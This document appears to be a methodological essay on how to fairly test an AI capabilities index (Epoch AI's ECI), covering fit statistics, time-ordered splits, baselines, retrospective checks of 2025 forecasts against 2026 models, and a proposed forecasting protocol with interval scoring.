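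R² also depends on how widely the scores vary. Suppose the typical error is 10 percentage points. If the scores come from both weak and strong models and have a standard deviation of 23 points, R² is 1 − 10²/23², or 0.81. Among frontier models whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same errors give an R² of zero. An index can have a high R² across all models and still be useless for telling the leading ones apart. It is more informative to report errors in percentage points, with a separate figure for frontier models.

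Predicting scores on a benchmark that was left out of the fit entirely is harder, because the fit provides neither its difficulty nor its slope. The tester has to estimate both from a few models' scores and then predict the rest. The Cyber ECI includes many cybersecurity benchmarks that Epoch AI leaves out of the general ECI, so predicting those scores from the general ECI would be a fair test. The benchmarks in Epoch AI's mathematics and software indices can't be used this way, because they are also part of the general ECI.

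### How release dates make prediction look easy

Newer models tend to score higher on almost everything, so even a predictor that uses only release dates can do well on a random split. For example, suppose we hide GPT-5 and estimate its ECI from the record-setting models just before and after it in Epoch AI's September 2026 table, which are o3-pro (147.5, June 2025) and GPT-5 Pro (150.3, October 2025). A straight line between them gives 148.9 at GPT-5's release date, about one point below its actual score of 150.

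Now suppose we have only the models released before September 2024. A least-squares line through the five record-setters from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives 131, which is 19 points too low. Both predictions used only release dates, but for the first we had models from just before and just after the one we were predicting.

A random split makes the test easier than real forecasting. Most of the hidden models were released around the same time as models that stay in the fit, often including some from the same developer. Those models were also tested on the same new benchmarks, so the fit has a good estimate of how hard the benchmarks are. A forecaster has neither these models' results nor the difficulty estimates. The time-horizon test used a random split, so it has this weakness.

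In a time-ordered split, the tester fits the index to all results from before a cutoff date and predicts the later ones. Different effort settings of one model, and near-copies released a few weeks apart, should stay on the same side of the cutoff.

### What the index has to beat

R² compares predictions with the average score, which is a weak baseline when scores rise every year. A better baseline is to predict that the next frontier model will score the same as the current best. If an index isn't more accurate than that, its forecasts are useless for the period tested.

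The index can also be compared with the benchmark's own trend, a line fitted to the logits of its best scores over time. If that line predicts later scores as well as the index does, the other 37 benchmarks haven't improved the forecast. Ho and colleagues suggest that extending a benchmark's own trend may work better where a single capability number fits badly. The index should predict better on new benchmarks, which have only two or three scores, all near zero.

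For claims about capability, the most important baseline to compare the index with is release date alone. The tester fits a curve from release date to score using all models, not only the best ones, and uses it to predict each later model's score. An index that measures something real should predict scores better than this curve does for models that are unusually strong or weak for their age.

### Two cutoffs

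Ho and colleagues extended the frontier trend from the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated capability over the following year. They deliberately chose about the worst possible date for this test, because the first reasoning models appeared that month and every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

The apparent size of the shortfall depends on where the line starts. In Epoch AI's later data, the line through the five models from GPT-4 onward misses GPT-5 by 19 points, hardly better than using the last value as the forecast, which misses by 20. Meta's LLaMA-65B came out 18 days before GPT-4 and scores only 110. Adding it makes the line four times as steep and reduces the miss to 10 points. Most of that improvement is luck, because a weak model from February 2023 is weak evidence about progress in 2025.

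A cutoff at the end of 2025 gives a much better result. A line fitted to the nine reasoning models that had set records by then rises 13.1 points a year. The table compares this line with the last value, GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 155.1.

| Next record-setters | Release date | ECI | Trend | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 156.2 | 156.2 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 158.6 | 157.2 | 155.1 |
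| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 162.5 | 160.7 | 155.1 |

The trend's average error is 1.5 points, compared with 4.7 for the last value. This comparison favors the trend because it includes only models that set new records, which the last value can never predict correctly. Comparing the two on fixed dates is fairer. On February 1, the best score was still 155.1, so the last value was exactly right and the trend was one point too high. On June 1, the trend was off by 1.3 points and the last value by 6.6.

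The straight line worked while developers kept improving models in the same way, but failed when they found a new way. Both exercises are easier than real forecasts because they use capability estimates from a fit made in September 2026 instead of refitting the old table.

### The 2025 forecast in 2026

A forecast published before the result avoids that problem. Ho and colleagues' rate of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 ECI points a year, and GPT-6 Astra came out almost 13 months after GPT-5. Barry and Jaeho Lee put Astra's score at 166, and another Epoch AI page lists it as 167. The table starts from GPT-5's score of 150 and projects it forward to September 3, 2026, at several rates.

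| Assumption | Forecast | Error against 166 |
|---|---|---|
| No change since GPT-5 | 150 | −16 |
| 0.42 units a year, the rate with models from before 2023 | 161 | −5 |
| 0.55 units a year, the main forecast | 164 | −2 |
| 0.69 units a year, the rate since spring 2024 | 168 | +2 |

The main forecast did well. Its 95% interval for the yearly rate, 0.45 to 0.67 units, gives a score between 161.5 and 167 for that date. That range leaves out the scatter of individual models around the trend. But the result doesn't show that 0.55 was a better estimate of the yearly rate than 0.69, because a two-point error is smaller than the uncertainty in a frontier model's score. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval, for instance, ran from 159.3 to 165.8.

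By November the main forecast may have been too low. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page comparing that model with its rivals, lists a best score of 173 among 240 models. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If the 173 belongs to a model released around that date, it is 6.5 points above the main forecast and three above the top of its interval. The 90% interval in Epoch AI's own September 1 forecast for November 12, 164.5 to 174.1, would still contain it. Ho and colleagues' forecast for October 2028, 4.4 units, corresponds to an ECI of about 192, so the frontier would be ahead of the pace that forecast implies.

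### When the ruler changes before the check

Re-estimating the scores can make a comparison like this less accurate. We can measure the effect by converting the 2025 estimates for well-known models into ECI points and comparing them with the September 2026 table. Ho and colleagues list 15 such models besides the two anchors. These models' scores changed by 0.9 points on average, and the largest change was 2.3 points, for Claude Opus 4. Re-estimating therefore can't explain the 16-point rise from GPT-5 to Astra, but it could explain the two-point error.

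Later editions of the index moved some scores further:

| Model | September 2026 table | Later page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 148 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 152 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 153 |

Opus 4.5 went from slightly behind GPT-5 Pro to slightly ahead, although neither model had changed. A similar shift at the top could account for a few points of the 173, so the apparent speedup since September needs to be checked within a single fit.

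New benchmarks are a more serious problem. Suppose that developers in 2026 concentrated on long computer tasks and that Epoch AI added several benchmarks of such tasks. The index could then reach the predicted value without the progress that Ho and colleagues had meant to forecast, because gains on the new benchmarks could make up for a shortfall on the 2025 tests.

One remedy is to keep the 2025 difficulties and slopes fixed and score each new model on the old benchmarks only, but strong models saturate those benchmarks. On the toy curve for FrontierMath Tier 4 in *a benchmark is a sensor*, Astra's 97.6% would put it at about 180, far above its actual 166. The old scale is imprecise at the top and the new one measures something slightly different, so a tester should report both results.

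### From an index value to a test score

Predicting a benchmark score from the index requires that benchmark's curve, even if the index forecast is perfect. The toy curve for Tier 4 reaches 50% at an index value of 161.6 and 95% at 176, so its slope is about 0.204.

| Model | ECI | Expected score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 148 | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 151 | 10% | 20% |
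| Claude Opus 4.5 | 152 | 12% | 5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 71% | 97.6% |

Both OpenAI models did better than expected and both Claude models did worse, which matches their general strengths and weaknesses in mathematics. Using Astra's separate mathematics index of 170 would have given a prediction of 85%, closer to its actual score. The toy curve is crude, as the post warns, and it describes the private problems, while the actual scores are for the corrected set.

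The total error for Astra has two sources. The 2025 trend predicted an ECI of 164, which gives an expected score of 62%. Using the true ECI of 166 would have raised the expected score to 71%, and the remaining 27 points of error come from the curve. The index forecast gets most of the attention, but it was the smaller source of error. A test that checks only whether the ECI matched the trend would miss the error from the curve.

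### Outcomes that aren't test scores

The strongest test compares the measure with results that people care about for their own sake. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes fairly close to providing such results. It estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
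| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between those months, OpenAI's standard flagship model went from GPT-5.4, with an ECI of 156.5, to Astra, at 166. The logits of the two rows rose by 1.05 and 1.28 over those 9.5 ECI points, which gives slopes of 0.11 and 0.13 if we treat the rows as benchmarks. Both slopes lie between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI. Scores on real research tasks seem to rise with general capability about as much as scores on ordinary benchmarks do.

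The curves only describe the existing results, since a curve with two free parameters can always fit results from two dates. OpenAI's researchers may also use models that the public can't, and the mix of tasks may have changed. If the curves hold, agents should complete about 65% of the shorter tasks and 58% of the longer ones at an ECI of 173. A later update from OpenAI could confirm or refute this prediction.

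The index does much worse when we convert it into a time horizon. If the 50% horizon doubles with every five ECI points, starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, it should have been about 9 hours in March and 33 hours in October. In October, agents still succeeded slightly less than half the time on OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour tasks, so the conversion is too high by roughly a factor of ten. Naam also argues that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are too high for research work at both OpenAI and Google.

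Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. With a slope of 0.11, the gap between 79% and 25% equals 22 ECI points, or a year and a half of frontier progress. No index of AI models can predict this gap by itself, because the gap comes from the tasks. Predicting it also requires a difficulty estimate for each kind of work or, as with the demand scales, for each task.

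User experience can also diverge from test scores. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but in many ways less useful than before, and kept using mostly Claude Opus 5.5. One person's preference is weak evidence, but a blind comparison in which many people do their usual work with two models would test whether the one with the higher index is more useful.

Paid remote work is another natural outcome to test the measure against. However, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, to fit its four-axis model, so those scores can't serve as an outside test of the axes. An outside test would require fitting the axes without the freelance results, then checking whether they predict which AI models get more projects accepted.

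Success rates aren't enough to measure productivity, because a person may spend as long checking an agent's work as they would have spent doing it themselves. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers show that the researchers value the agents highly, but not how much more research they finish with them. An experiment could give randomly chosen workers models with different index values and measure how much the workers produce.

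### What a shared time trend leaves over

The AI Futures Project estimates that revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. When the frontier gains 14 points a year, this is the same as revenue growing 8.6-fold every year. So when progress is steady, we can't tell whether revenue follows capability or simply rises over time as more customers sign up. Any other quantity that grows along with AI has the same problem.

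Spending on AI agents can rise sharply without a similar rise in capability. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, was 62% higher in October than in September. The top capability score rises by only about one point in a typical month, so most of the increase in spending probably came from people using agents more.

Partial correlation measures what remains of a relationship after we remove a third variable, here time. Let r_xy be the correlation between the index and the logarithm of revenue, and let r_xt and r_yt be their correlations with the date. The partial correlation is

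(r_xy − r_xt r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²)).

If the index and revenue correlate at 0.95, and each correlates with the date at 0.97, their partial correlation controlling for the date is (0.95 − 0.941)/0.059, or about 0.15. It can be this low even if the index really drives revenue, because the data contain hardly any variation apart from a steady rise.

More years of data help only slowly. With the 13 reasoning models that set records up to June 2026, the partial correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Comparing many models at one point in time is more promising. If customers choosing among 30 models in the same month spend more on those with a higher index at a given price, the shared trend can't be the reason. Advertising and existing contracts could be, so the comparison would need to account for them.

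### A protocol

A fair test of an index needs these steps, most of them before the results arrive:

1. Publish the score table and the code, with a date. Epoch AI's current method shows how many choices this includes: which models qualify, where to clip perfect scores, the priors, the anchor models and the rule for repeating a fit that fails its checks.
2. Name the targets. They should include the index on fixed dates, scores on several benchmarks under a stated harness, at least one benchmark that is not in the index, and one outside outcome with its data source.
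3. Give a 90% interval for every forecast. For benchmark scores, make one forecast from the date and another to complete once the new model's index is known, calculated without the target benchmark. The difference separates errors in the trend from errors in the curve.
4. Make the same forecasts, also with intervals, from the last value, the benchmark's own trend and release date alone.
5. Settle each forecast on a date chosen in advance, because a strong new model may wait weeks for enough scores to qualify. Report the result on both the frozen scale and the current one.

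The forecast should come from one fit specified in advance, because a forecaster who could choose between fits afterward would be hard to prove wrong. *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* (2026), which describes the four-axis model, projects that the frontier will pass the top human groups on Fluid Intelligence in 2027 and 2028 if the trend stays linear. But four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently, which shifts such dates by anywhere from a few months to years.

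The scoring rule should reward narrow intervals and penalize misses, as the interval score does. For a 90% interval, the score is the interval's width plus 20 times the result's distance outside it, so lower is better. Epoch AI's interval for September 3, 2026, 162.0 to 170.8, contained Astra's 166 and scores 8.8. An interval of the same width centered on the last value, 162.5, would also have contained 166 and scored 8.8, so this forecast couldn't show that the trend was useful.

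The forecast for November 12 was more demanding. If the best ECI on that date was 173, Epoch AI's interval scores 9.6, where lower is better. An equally wide interval centered on 162.5 ends at 167.3, so it misses by 5.7 points and scores about 124. The trend forecast would score much better, but only because the trend had ten weeks to move away from 162.5.

One such win isn't evidence about calibration. Correct 90% intervals contain ten results out of ten only 35% of the time, and intervals that are too narrow can also contain every result in a short series by luck. With 20 independent forecasts, correct intervals would miss five or more results only about 4% of the time, so five misses would be good evidence that the intervals are too narrow. Successive records on one trend aren't independent, because a single change of pace can make all the forecasts miss. The 20 forecasts should therefore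 cover different benchmarks, developers and periods.
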